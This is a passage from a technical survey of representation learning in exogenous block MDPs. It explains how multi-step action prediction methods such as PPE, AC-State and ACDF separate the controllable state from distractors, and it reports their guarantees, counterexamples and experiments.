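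$$\frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a) + \rho(x')},$$

where $\rho(x')$ is the overall frequency of $x'$. This depends only on the ratio of $T(x' \mid x,a)$ to $\rho(x')$. In an Ex-BMDP, with data from a policy that ignores the exogenous state, the ratio is

$$\frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{\rho(x')} = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{\rho(s')} \cdot \frac{T(e' \mid e)}{\rho(e')}.$$

The exogenous factor equals 1 if $e'$ is a fresh random draw at every step, so HOMER can ignore camera grain. But suppose that one of the eight equally likely cloud patterns stays in place for a whole episode. The factor is then 8 when the two observations have the same pattern and 0 when they don't. The classifier can reject seven out of eight impostors from the clouds alone, but only if it has a separate code for each pattern.

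HOMER has a guarantee for ordinary block MDPs, but its bound on the number of episodes includes a term that grows with the eighth power of the total number of abstract states. Going from the cart's 15 endogenous states to all 240 would multiply that term by $16^8$, or about 4.3 billion. HOMER may need fewer episodes than this upper bound, but the bound is too large to be useful in a busy scene.

Reconstruction has a similar problem. In an autoencoder, a decoder redraws the observation from the encoder's code, so the code must include the clouds in the sky. With enough codes, the autoencoder separates all 240 states of the street, and with too few it may even discard the endogenous part.

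Misra and colleagues illustrate this with observations made of bits, where one bit gives the state and the rest are coin flips. Suppose there are ten bits, the state bit is 1 in 90% of observations, and the code holds a single bit. Storing the state leaves nine coin flips to guess, which gives 4.5 errors on average. Storing one coin flip and always guessing 1 for the state gives $8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 4.1$ errors on average. The encoder that ignores the state therefore reconstructs the observation better.

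### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), avoids both over-abstraction and under-abstraction by predicting a whole fixed sequence of actions, called a path. The agent follows a path without looking at its observations, so its actions cannot depend on the exogenous state. PPE requires that episodes nearly always start in the same endogenous state and that actions affect the endogenous state nearly deterministically.

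PPE starts with the empty path and repeats four steps for each time step of the episode:

1. Extend every remaining path by each possible action.
2. Run many episodes. In each one, choose one of the extended paths at random, follow it from the start, and save the final observation and the number of the path.
3. Train a classifier to name the path from the final observation.
4. Compare the classifier's probabilities for each pair of paths. If they are nearly the same across the saved observations, delete one of the two paths.

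The comparison works because of the same cancellation as before. Let $\Upsilon$ be the set of extended paths and $s$ the endogenous state of the final observation $x$. Each path is equally likely, so the best classifier gives path $v$ the probability

$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid v)}{\sum_{v' \in \Upsilon} P(s \mid v')}.$$

If the effects of actions are exactly deterministic and $m$ paths reach $s$, each of those paths receives probability $1/m$ and all others receive zero. Two paths to the same state always receive the same probability, whatever the clouds look like. The probabilities of two paths to different states differ by $2/|\Upsilon|$ on average. PPE deletes one of two paths when the measured difference between them is at most $\tfrac{5}{8}/|\Upsilon|$, which allows for errors in the trained classifier.

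On the ring road, let each episode start at stop 1. After one action, the three paths lead to stops 6, 1 and 2, so PPE keeps them all. Extending them gives nine paths, which reach only five different stops:

| Stop reached | Paths of two actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forward–back, back–forward, wait–wait |
| 2 | Forward–wait, wait–forward |
| 3 | Forward–forward |
| 5 | Back–back |
| 6 | Back–wait, wait–back |

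From an image taken at stop 1, the classifier cannot tell apart the three paths that lead there, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. The predicted probabilities for two paths to different stops differ by $2/9 \approx 0.22$ on average, well above the threshold of about 0.07. PPE therefore keeps one path to each stop and deletes the other four, and the next round begins with 15 extended paths instead of 27. There are 19,683 possible sequences of nine actions, but PPE never compares more than $6 \times 3 = 18$ paths in one round.

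The surviving paths also provide an encoder, which assigns each observation to a path that probably led to it. The deletions show how the states connect. Suppose PPE adds a backward move to the path to stop 2, then deletes the new path as a duplicate of the path to stop 1. This means that moving back from stop 2 leads to stop 1. PPE thus maps the endogenous states without a reward or a model of the images.

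### How much data PPE needs

With probability at least $1-\delta$, PPE finds a set of paths that covers the endogenous states, using a number of episodes of order

$$O\!\left((SA)^2\,H\,\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of endogenous states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of time steps in an episode. $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate classifiers, and $|\mathcal F|$ is its size. The acceptable probability of failure is $\delta$, and $O$ hides constant factors. The expression omits a smaller logarithmic term in $S$, $A$ and $H$ that appears in the full theorem.

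The square comes from having to distinguish up to $SA$ paths, and the factor $H$ comes from repeating this at each time step. The bound does not depend on the number of exogenous states or possible images. For the cart, using 15 states instead of 240 reduces $(SA)^2$ by a factor of 256. The bound stays the same if the sky has a million patterns instead of eight.

Complicated scenery can still indirectly increase the amount of data needed. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains the best possible classifier, and recognising the cart against a busy background may require a larger $\mathcal F$. The logarithm softens this effect, since squaring the size of $\mathcal F$ only doubles $\log|\mathcal F|$.

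The near-determinism requirement is more restrictive. For every state and action, the transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic model by a total of at most $1/(4SH)$. With $S = 15$ states and $H = 20$ time steps, this is 1/1200. A chance of wheel slip counts twice toward this total, because it lowers the probability of moving and raises the probability of staying by the same amount. The theorem therefore applies only if the wheels slip in at most one of 2,400 attempts on average. Efroni and colleagues regard near-deterministic dynamics as common in robotics, but many real vehicles would probably not meet this requirement.

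Once PPE has covered the endogenous states, the agent can learn to earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the endogenous part, the agent can plan on the map. Otherwise, it learns from full observations. In both cases, the additional data needed does not grow with the number of exogenous states.

### How PPE performed

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock, a task in which one wrong action makes the main reward unreachable for the rest of the episode. The agent chooses among ten actions at each step, and only two sequences avoid the dead end. One ends in a reward of 1 and the other in 0.1. Choosing 40 actions at random finds the larger reward with probability about $10^{-40}$. The observations also contain exogenous bits that each flip with probability 0.1 per step, and a fixed transformation mixes these bits with the rest of the observation.

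The experiments used locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. A lock counted as solved if the algorithm reached at least half of the best average reward within 500,000 episodes. By the median of five runs, PPE solved all four locks. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved none on its own and only the 5-step and 10-step locks with an exploration bonus. HOMER, one-step action prediction and a reward-dependent method based on bisimulation solved none.

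A smaller test showed why HOMER and one-step prediction failed. Without exogenous noise, HOMER learned to tell the endogenous states apart, but its accuracy fell sharply with 100 exogenous bits. One-step prediction lost little accuracy when the noise was added, but it had trouble separating the two good states even without noise. The theory predicts both failures. However, the lock was built to be difficult for such methods, so the results are weak evidence of how often the failures occur elsewhere.

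The other test used images of a 7 × 7 grid with five coloured ellipses drifting across it. The endogenous state was the agent's position and direction, which have at most 196 combinations. With 200,000 episodes per time step, PPE no longer merged any paths that led to different states. With 500,000 episodes, it still failed to merge 56 of the roughly 200,000 pairs of paths compared, even though both paths in each of those 56 pairs led to the same state. Such duplicates waste some effort but leave no state unexplored, and the agent earned the best possible reward by planning with the resulting map.

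### AC-State

PPE has to return to the same starting state again and again, which is impractical for most robots outside a simulator. Lamb and colleagues designed AC-State to learn from one continuous recording. It takes two observations that are $k$ steps apart, where $k$ is a random number from 1 to a maximum $K$, and predicts the first action between them. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{AC}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\log p\bigl(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k\bigr)\bigr].$$

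Many encoders can minimise this loss, including one that copies the whole image. AC-State therefore chooses whichever of them uses the fewest codes. Searching through all of them isn't feasible for a neural network, so Lamb and colleagues approximate this rule. They penalise the amount of information that passes through the encoder, and they use vector quantisation, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry from a limited list of learned codes.

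Other multi-step methods predict more than the first action. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) trains a model to recover every action between the first and last latent states, so that the representation keeps unstable modes, which are patterns of motion where small deviations grow. Lamb and colleagues themselves find it surprising that the first action could be enough.

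They claimed that AC-State recovers the endogenous state exactly, given unlimited data and the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many endogenous states, and actions have deterministic effects on them.
- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other in at most $D$ steps, and training includes all gaps up to $D$.
- The policy that collects the data ignores the exogenous state, tries every action in every endogenous state, and reaches every state that it is possible to reach in a given number of steps.

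The cancellation shows that the endogenous state is sufficient for the best prediction. Lamb and colleagues also prove that no coarser grouping of the observations is sufficient. They consider two different states that the agent can reach from the same starting state in the same number of steps. If some first action leaves only one of them reachable, then the probability of that action, given the start and end of the path, is positive for one state and zero for the other, so merging the two makes the prediction worse. If every first action leaves both reachable, the same argument applies to the rest of the path, which is one step shorter. Levine and colleagues later showed that the guarantee fails as stated.

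Random actions satisfy the conditions on the data, but they explore slowly when mistakes set the agent back. Lamb and colleagues therefore also let the agent plan. The agent counts transitions between codes to build a map, picks a code it has rarely seen and follows a short route to it. The first action of each trip is random, and AC-State learns to predict that action. The later actions depend only on the codes, so the clouds affect them only if they affect the codes. This may happen early in training, and the cancellation then holds only approximately.

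### A robot arm in front of a television

Lamb and colleagues collected 14,000 samples over six hours from a robot arm moving at random among nine positions in a 3 × 3 grid, with walls between some of them. A television played a video behind the arm, lights flashed, toy birds dipped and people walked past. To measure what each encoder had learned, they trained another network to predict the arm's true position from the encoder's code, and compared the transitions between codes with the arm's real transitions.

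| Method | Position named correctly | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |
| One-step action prediction | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Autoencoder | 20.82% | 82.2% |

When Lamb and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw the scene from AC-State's codes, it placed the arm correctly and left the television screen blank. One-step prediction also discarded the background, but it merged the three positions in the middle row of the grid. The walls kept these positions far enough apart that one-step prediction could be perfect without distinguishing them, just as on the ring road. This is strong evidence that the short gap between observations caused the error. The experiment had only nine positions, so it cannot show how AC-State would handle an arm with many joints. Lamb and colleagues say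 that such problems have too many combinations for a finite list of states.

In a simulator of real houses where the camera's vertical angle changed at random, AC-State also beat an autoencoder, a contrastive method and a model that predicted the next image, both at keeping the agent's location and at discarding the angle. This result is less convincing because the "action" that AC-State learned to predict was the agent's next location, so the training labels already contained much of the information it was supposed to find.

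### Exploring one maze among nine

In another experiment, each observation showed nine mazes side by side, with an agent in each. AC-State received the actions of only one agent. If each agent has $c$ possible positions, the nine agents together have $c^9$ possible arrangements, yet AC-State recovered the controlled agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples.

A harder version had 68 positions to find and extra actions that sent the agent back to its starting point. Acting at random reached at most a quarter of them. With 25,000 samples, AC-State with planning reached all 68, and its map had no transition errors. Contrastive learning and an autoencoder each reached 20 positions, a model that predicted the next image reached 25, and all three had transition errors above 90%. In this task a poor encoder also leads to poor data, because the agent uses the encoder to decide where to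 go next.

The maze also shows how closely the practical method follows the rule of using the fewest codes. Lamb and colleagues varied the maximum number that the encoder could use:

| Codes available | Positions explored | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.9% | 25.4% |
| 60 | 97.1% | 8.7% |
| 70 | 98.5% | 4.4% |
| 80 | 100% | 0.0% |

AC-State needed more than 70 codes to find all 68 positions. In one run that Lamb and colleagues tracked, it was using 77 codes after 20,000 samples, so some positions had more than one code. These results suggest setting a generous limit on the number of codes in a new environment, where the true number of states is unknown, because a few duplicate codes did much less harm than having too few.

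## When action prediction misses part of the controllable state

AC-State trains on pairs of observations up to $D$ steps apart, where $D$ is the diameter, the length of the shortest route between the two endogenous states that are farthest apart. Levine and colleagues found that this maximum gap can be far too short, and that in some environments no gap is long enough.

### A road with two loops

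One of their counterexamples has four states, which can stand for stops on a figure-of-eight road. A cart has two actions, left and right, which differ only at stop a. Left takes the cart to b, then c, then back to a. Right takes it to d, then back to a. At b, c and d, either action moves the cart to its next stop. The shortest route between two stops is longest from b to d and from d to c, at three steps each, so $D = 3$.

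Only the choice at a makes a difference, so telling later stops apart helps to predict the first action only when the first observation shows a. The cart can then be at the following stops:

| Steps after a | First action left | First action right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d |
| 2 | c | a |
| 3 | a | b or d |
| 4 | b or d | a or c |

In the first three rows, c and d never appear together. The predictor is given the number of steps between the observations, so an encoder can give c and d the same code without making any of these predictions worse. The fourth row is the first to contain both, and there the cart reaches d if it went left and c if it went right. AC-State with a maximum gap of $K = D = 3$ therefore uses only three codes. This is an error because the cart can control whether it reaches c or d four steps after leaving a.

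### How far ahead the model has to look

The witness distance $W(x, y)$ between two states is the smallest number $k$ such that some state, called the witness, leads to both $x$ and $y$ in exactly $k$ steps. The witness may be $x$ or $y$ itself. On the figure-of-eight road, $W(c,d) = 4$ and the witness is $a$.

Lamb and colleagues prove that merging two states makes the prediction worse, but their proof works only if training includes a gap as long as the witness distance between those states. They take for granted that this distance never exceeds $D$.

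Levine and colleagues prove that a finite witness distance is at most

$$2D^2 + D,$$

which is 21 when $D = 3$. The reason has to do with loops. From a, the cart can return to a in two steps or in three, and by combining these loops it can return after any larger number of steps. Stop d is one step beyond a and c is two steps beyond it. The cart can thus reach d after 1, 3, 4, 5, … steps and c after 2, 4, 5, 6, … steps, and the first number on both lists is 4.

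In general, if the environment isn't periodic, every state has a set of loops whose lengths share no common factor. The shortest takes at most $D+1$ steps and the longest at most $2D+1$. By a theorem of Issai Schur, combinations of these loops produce every length from $D \times 2D = 2D^2$ upwards. An agent can loop for $2D^2$ steps and then take up to $D$ more to reach another state, or it can loop for the same total number of steps and end where it began.

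The four-stop road needs a gap of only 4, so 21 is much larger than necessary there. But the required gap can grow quadratically with the diameter. A circular road with 19 stops and one shortcut that reduces a lap to 17 steps has a diameter of 18, and AC-State fails on it for every $K$ up to 136. Levine and colleagues use pairs of primes like 17 and 19 to construct such roads for arbitrarily large diameters.

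### Why periodic environments defeat every horizon

Suppose the short loop also has a stop e, so that right leads to d, then e, then a. Both loops now take three steps. One step after leaving a, the cart is at b or d. After two steps it is at c or e, and after three it is back at a, whatever it did.

No starting point leads to both b and c in the same number of steps, because b always comes one step after a and c always comes two steps after it. Their witness distance is therefore infinite. Larger gaps don't help, because once the cart has returned to a, the first action no longer affects where it is. Three codes are enough for the best possible prediction: one for a, one for b and c, and one for d and e.

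The resulting map wrongly makes a deterministic road look random. From the code for b and c, driving on leads half the time to a and half the time back to the same code. An agent with this map cannot predict where it will be after going left and then taking three more actions.

### Adding a forward model

ACDF, the method that Levine and colleagues propose, uses a longer gap and adds a forward model $g$ that predicts the next code:

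$$L_{\text{ACDF}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k \in \{1,\dots,D'\}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\log p\bigl(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k\bigr)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\log g\bigl(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid \phi(x_t), a_t\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $D'$ is at least as large as every finite witness distance. Among the encoders that minimise the loss, ACDF again chooses one with the fewest codes.

On the five-stop road, the cart spends two steps of every lap at a merged code, and each time two codes are equally likely to come next. The forward part of the loss therefore averages at least $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.46$ per step. With five separate codes this part is zero, so ACDF gives each stop its own code.

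A forward model doesn't always separate the phases of a periodic environment, and it shouldn't always. Suppose the cart moves back and forth between two stops regardless of its actions, which only set the colour of its lamp. An encoder that stores only the colour has zero forward loss. It is also correct, because the agent cannot influence the cart's position, which therefore belongs in the exogenous part. The general proof uses the same idea. States in different phases either have different futures, which the forward model detects, or differ only in something exogenous.

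On the four-stop road, only the longer gap separates c and d. The forward model does not separate them, because both lead to a and the next code stays perfectly predictable when they are merged. The forward model is also not enough on its own, since an encoder that gives every observation the same code makes the next code trivial to predict. Levine and colleagues also construct environments where ACDF fails for every $K$ up to about $D^2/4$, so its guarantee of finding one of the smallest valid splits requires a large enough $D'$ as well as unlimited data.

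Training a forward model on learned codes is awkward because the codes keep changing. Levine and colleagues therefore considered predicting every action between the two observations, not just the first. This would work on the five-stop road, but they found a six-state environment where it still merges two states that should be separate.

### Simulations and image mazes

The first tests used environments with only ten possible observations, so Levine and colleagues could try every possible encoder. Any mistakes therefore came from limited data rather than from training a neural network. They repeated each test 50 times with random actions.

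One environment was a circular road with five stops and a shortcut that reduced a lap to three steps, so $D = 4$. After 3,200 steps of data, AC-State never found a correct encoder with the fewest states for $K$ up to 6, but found one in 96% of runs at $K = 7$. ACDF succeeded in every run, even at $K = 1$, because its forward model made the longer gap unnecessary.

A ten-state road with $D = 9$ was harder. These are the success rates after 16,000 steps:

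| Maximum gap $K$ | AC-State | ACDF |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 0% | 96% |
| 16 | 0% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 100% |

ACDF needed a much shorter gap than the general bound for this road, which is 171. AC-State's decline after $K = 22$ shows that an unnecessarily long gap can also hurt performance when data are limited. Even in a control environment where AC-State should work, the forward model reduced the amount of data needed. With 400 steps and $K = 5$, ACDF succeeded in 98% of runs and AC-State in 42%.

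The image tests used the nine side-by-side mazes from the AC-State experiments and a periodic variant in which each maze was a track of 40 positions. Both actions moved the agent one place forward, except at every fifth position, where one of them made it jump by a multiple of ten places. Each data set had 5,000 random transitions. To test an encoder, Levine and colleagues planned routes on its learned map and followed them without looking at new images. A training run counted as a success if at least 98% of 1,000 routes ended in the right place.

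| Environment | AC-State | ACDF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes | 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
| Periodic mazes | 1 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

The one unsuccessful ACDF run reached 97.5%, while the 19 unsuccessful AC-State runs ranged from 19% to about 75%. This is strong evidence that the forward model helps in a periodic environment, but weaker evidence for the full method. The largest finite witness distance in the periodic mazes is 10, so the theory requires $K = 10$, but ACDF worked there only at $K = 1$. In the preliminary runs, it failed with every random seed at $K = 5$ and $K = 10$. Since $K = 10$ is sufficient with unlimited data, the failures probably come from the training or the amount of data. Short gaps are therefore a better starting point for ACDF.

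### One waiting place is enough

Levine and colleagues concede that AC-State's failures are "edge cases" in a sense. If at least one endogenous state has a transition to itself, the environment cannot be periodic and no witness distance exceeds $D$. An agent starting from that state can make its routes to two other states equally long by waiting before it takes the shorter one. For example, if the cart on the four-stop road could wait at a, it could reach c in two steps by going left and driving on, and d in two steps by waiting and then going right.

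Most delivery carts can stand still, so this failure shouldn't affect them. It could matter for a machine that has to keep moving, such as an aircraft in flight.

Copying frames of a recording to imitate waiting does not work, because the copies also freeze the exogenous features. Suppose a warning light beside the road switches on or off at every real step. The model can then infer from the light whether an odd or even number of steps were real. This helps it predict the action, so training can lead the encoder to store the light.

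### When actions have random effects

AC-State and ACDF assume that actions have deterministic effects on the endogenous state, and PPE, the path-elimination algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, allows only very rare exceptions. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) removed this condition for ordinary block MDPs. Its algorithm, MusIK, learns a set of policies that reach the different latent states at each time step of an episode.

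To build the policies for step $h$, MusIK works backwards from step $h-1$. At each earlier step $t$, the agent takes a random action and then follows a randomly chosen policy from the set it has just built for the remaining steps. A model learns to predict both the action and the choice of policy from the observations at steps $t$ and $h$. Because the agent makes both choices uniformly at random, Bayes' rule gives

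$$P(a, j \mid s_t, s_h) = \frac{P(s_h \mid s_t, a, j)}{\sum_{a', j'} P(s_h \mid s_t, a', j')},$$

where $j$ is the number of the policy. The most probable pair is thus also the one most likely to reach $s_h$. This remains true if the cart's wheels slip, since slipping changes the probabilities but not the reason for choosing the largest.

For every state that some policy can reach with probability at least $\varepsilon$, MusIK finds a policy that reaches it with at least a quarter of the best possible probability. With high probability, it does so within a number of episodes of order

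$$\frac{A^2 S^{10} H^4\,\bigl(A S^3 + \log|\Phi|\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $\Phi$ is the set of candidate encoders, and $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of latent states, actions and time steps, as before. But an ordinary block MDP has no separate exogenous part, so $S$ has to include the clouds, and the bound grows even faster with $S$ than HOMER's does. Mhammedi and colleagues call this dependence loose, but MusIK does not solve the problem of distractors.

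Algorithms that allow both random effects and exogenous features have so far had other restrictions. The algorithm in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles both, but it needs a simulator that can return the agent to any observation it has already seen, and it learns a policy for a given reward. Another algorithm, ExoRL, needs observations that already consist of separate variables, unlike camera images.

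All these guarantees also assume a finite set of endogenous states. *Sensorimotor World Models* combines a forward model with one-step action prediction for continuous states and actions. It acknowledges that none of the earlier guarantees applies there.

### Learning without resets

STEEL, the algorithm in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory*, has a bound on how much data it needs, like PPE, and learns without resets, like AC-State and ACDF. It repeats a fixed sequence of actions until the agent settles into a cycle, which must happen eventually if the effects of actions are deterministic. On the four-stop road, always choosing left produces the cycle a, b, c, and always choosing right produces a, d.

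The cycle repeatedly returns the agent to the same endogenous state while the scenery changes. STEEL collects images from different points of the cycle and trains classifiers to tell the collections apart. If no classifier can separate two collections, they show the same endogenous state. STEEL then chooses a new sequence that is certain to include an unknown transition, and repeats the process until the map is complete.

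The images in a collection must be nearly independent, so STEEL spaces them by the mixing time, the number of steps after which the exogenous state barely depends on where it started. The amount of data required grows at most linearly with a known upper limit on the mixing time and does not depend on the number of exogenous states. The exogenous state also need not be identifiable from each image. For example, the agent may switch off a television whose programme continues unseen.

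STEEL recovered the correct map and encoder in all 20 runs of every test. But in a simplified version of the nine mazes, it took about 41 million steps, while AC-State and ACDF had needed only thousands. STEEL's guarantee covers every environment that meets the conditions, which evidently requires caution that many environments don't need.

### When one image does not show the state

If a van hides the cart, a single image no longer reveals the cart's position, but a few earlier images and actions may. Wu, Evans and colleagues (2024) extend AC-State to such cases in *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs*. They assume that a short window of past observations and actions determines the endogenous state, and that a short window of future ones does too.

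Giving the model the whole history up to each of the two observations does not solve the problem. If the histories include actions, the later one contains the action to be predicted. If they contain only images, the model can use the images just before and after the action, which reduces the task to one-step prediction and brings back over-abstraction. Short past windows have the same weakness when they overlap. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the state is visible only at every fourth step. Overlapping windows let the model avoid the useful comparisons, and over longer gaps the first action has no detectable effect.

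Wu and colleagues' solution, MIK+A, describes the earlier state by its past window and the later state by its future window, so the steps between them remain hidden. Two encoders handle the two windows, and the agent uses only the first one after training. The best prediction then depends only on the two endogenous states, as in AC-State. But the last step of their proof relies on AC-State's theorem, so MIK+A has the same problem with short gaps and periodic environments. Levine and colleagues expect ACDF's correction to be easy to add.

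| Method | Ignores exogenous features | Allows random effects | Works without resets | Bounds the data needed | Allows hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | Yes | Very rare ones | No | Yes | No |
| AC-State, ACDF | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| STEEL | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MusIK | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MIK+A | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### What the recorded data must contain

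ACDF's guarantee requires every possible combination of a first observation, an action and a later observation up to $D'$ steps away to occur in the data with positive probability. One long recording may not meet this requirement. Suppose the traffic light repeats a three-step cycle while the cart drives around the five-stop road, and the light is green every time the cart reaches a. The recording then never shows a with a red light. Levine and colleagues therefore allow several recordings with different starting conditions, and they used 25 for the periodic mazes. MusIK and STEEL instead search for missing states, which requires an agent that can still act in the environment.

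The other requirement is that the policy ignore the exogenous features. When the wheels could slip and the driver obeyed the light, storing the light helped the encoder predict the action. Longer gaps between images have the same effect even if the cart never slips. Suppose the road is straight, the driver always drives on green and waits on red, and the light is equally likely to be red or green at each step. With one-step prediction, the cart's movement reveals the action, so the encoder doesn't need the light. Over two steps, the cart advances by exactly one stop half the time, and its two positions don't show whether the driver drove first or waited first. Both orders are equally likely given the positions alone, but a red light in the first image shows that the driver waited first, so storing the light improves the prediction.

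An encoder without the light therefore has an average loss of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ on these two-step predictions, while an encoder with the light can reach zero. Predicting further ahead prevents over-abstraction, but here it also means that training favors storing an exogenous feature. Storing the light happens to be useful because it matters for the delivery. If the driver slowed down whenever a cloud darkened the road, training would favor storing the clouds too.

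Later work has weakened this requirement but not removed it. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) allows drivers to remember where they have been and to change their habits between recordings, as long as the cart's movements remain independent of the exogenous features. The paper cites an argument by Misra and colleagues that experts would not base decisions on noise. That is plausible for clouds, but expert drivers do respond to traffic lights, which are also exogenous. Recordings of competent human driving will therefore usually violate the condition.

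## Separating controllable features in image-based world models

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on counting states. AC-State and ACDF choose the encoder with the fewest codes, but a robot arm whose joints can turn to any angle has infinitely many states. An encoder that stores only the arm and one that also stores the clouds both need infinitely many codes, so we can no longer choose between them by counting codes.

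ACRO (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) applied multi-step action prediction to continuous control. It learned an encoder without a reward, from fixed recordings that contained exogenous noise. An agent then learned its task from the encoder's output. Newer methods also train a forward model on their encoder's output. The encoder and the forward model together form a world model, which lets an agent plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

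### The sensorimotor world model

In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf train such a model on images and continuous actions. Each code $y_t = \phi(x_t)$ is now a list of real numbers. The encoder $\phi$, a forward model $g$ and a one-step inverse model $h$ train together on the loss

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|g(y_t, a_t) - y_{t+1}\|^2}_{L_{\text{fwd}}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(y_t, y_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2}_{L_{\text{inv}}},$$

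where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the inverse term.

With the forward term alone, the encoder can collapse, giving every image the same code and making $L_{\text{fwd}}$ zero. But the inverse model then receives the same input every time, so its best prediction is the average action, and its squared error equals the total variance of the action's components. In the paper's moving-dot tests, each component of the action is a random shift of up to 16 pixels in either direction, divided by 16, so its variance is about 0.35. For a single dot, the action has two components, so with $\lambda = 10$ a collapsed encoder has a loss of about $10 \times 2 \times 0.35 = 7$. An encoder that stores the dot's position can bring both terms to zero.

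The forward term discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable exogenous features. Suppose the code also contains the position of a second dot that moves at random, multiplied by a small factor $\varepsilon$. If the unpredictable part of its movement has variance $\sigma^2$, this adds $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ to the forward loss. The inverse loss doesn't fall, because the second dot carries no information about the action. The total loss is therefore lowest at $\varepsilon = 0$. This penalty replaces the rule of using the fewest codes, but it doesn't apply to a fixed background or a regular clock, since these have $\sigma^2 = 0$.

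### Tests with moving dots

Ivashkov and colleagues first used images of coloured dots, each encoded as 64 numbers. They measured how many directions the codes actually varied in using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by their share of the variance.

| Test | Dots in the image | Controllable dimensions | Directions with substantial variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One controlled dot | 2 | 2 |
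| Independent | Two dots, each with its own action | 4 | 4 |
| Coupled | Two dots that one action moves together | 2 | 2 |
| Distractor | One controlled dot and one that moves at random | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | Two independent dots, one coupled pair and one random dot | 6 | 6 |

For the single dot, a regular grid of positions produced a nearly square grid of codes. Each action shifted the code by about the same amount wherever the dot was, so $g(y, a) \approx y + \rho(a)$ for some function $\rho$, although the loss does not require this. Without the inverse term, all the codes shrank to a single point.

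In another test, they trained the model on images of a moving, rotating triangle, then trained a separate decoder to redraw the image from the code. When the recorded actions included both movement and rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle. When rotation was random and the recorded actions included only movement, it drew a round blur in the right place. Both cases used the same kind of images, so the difference came from the recorded actions.

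The loss does not guarantee results this good. The ring-road problem from one-step action prediction also arises here in continuous form. The dot moves at most 16 pixels along each axis, so an encoder could wrap each coordinate around a circle with a circumference of 33 pixels. The change in angle would still identify every action, and the next angle would be perfectly predictable. Both terms of the loss could therefore be zero even if positions 33 pixels apart shared a code. The trained encoder evidently learned the simpler solution without wrapping, but this was a result of the particular network and its training.

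The tests with dots also cannot show whether the codes follow the controllable state or only the actions, because the state and the actions have the same number of dimensions in every test. A test with a car would distinguish the two possibilities, because a car has two main controls but at least three controllable features (its heading and two position coordinates).

### Planning with the learned codes

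To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It samples 300 action sequences, uses the forward model to predict where each would lead, and keeps the 30 whose predicted final codes are closest to the goal's code. It then samples new sequences similar to these and repeats. Ivashkov and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), positioning a two-jointed arm (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and moving a cube with a gripper (Cube). In the main comparison, the goal was 25 steps ahead and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

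The sensorimotor model performed about as well as LeWorldModel (LeWM) on the first three tasks and better on Cube, where it succeeded in 84% of trials against LeWM's 59%. LeWM is a JEPA that prevents collapse with SIGReg, a regulariser that pushes the distribution of the codes towards a Gaussian.

The advantage on Cube is weaker evidence than it looks. In the re-run of LeWM, the forward model received one past image instead of the usual three on this task, and LeWM's own paper reports 74%. *CF-JEPA* also found that success on Cube stayed the same when the camera no longer showed the robot. The task's controller moves the gripper directly to a requested position, so the agent needs a good representation of the goal but hardly needs to perceive the current scene.

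$\lambda$ is also hard to tune. Its best value ranged from 0.1 for TwoRoom to 30 for Push-T, and the best value for TwoRoom made performance on Reacher nearly random. The codes also stored some controllable features less well than others. A small network could predict the orientation of the Push-T block from them with an $R^2$ of 0.88, against 0.99 from LeWM's codes. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) This fits the theory, because the pusher's movement already reveals the action, so the inverse term doesn't require information about the block.

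None of the four planning tasks contained an added distractor, so the evidence that the sensorimotor model discards distractors came only from the dots and the triangle.

### Separate controllable and uncontrollable blocks

Byrd, Wright and Ha ran the missing test for *CF-JEPA*. They added coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image, each at its own constant speed, without covering the task. They also proposed a model that gives such things a place of their own. It divides the 192 numbers of the code into a controllable block $y^c$ of 128 and an uncontrollable block $y^u$ of 64, and its loss has four parts:

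- A forward loss uses two separate predictors. One predicts the next $y^c$ from the current $y^c$ and the action, and the other predicts the next $y^u$ from the current $y^u$ alone.
- An inverse loss requires $y^c$ to reveal the action.
- An adversarial loss trains a network to predict the action from $y^u$, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail.
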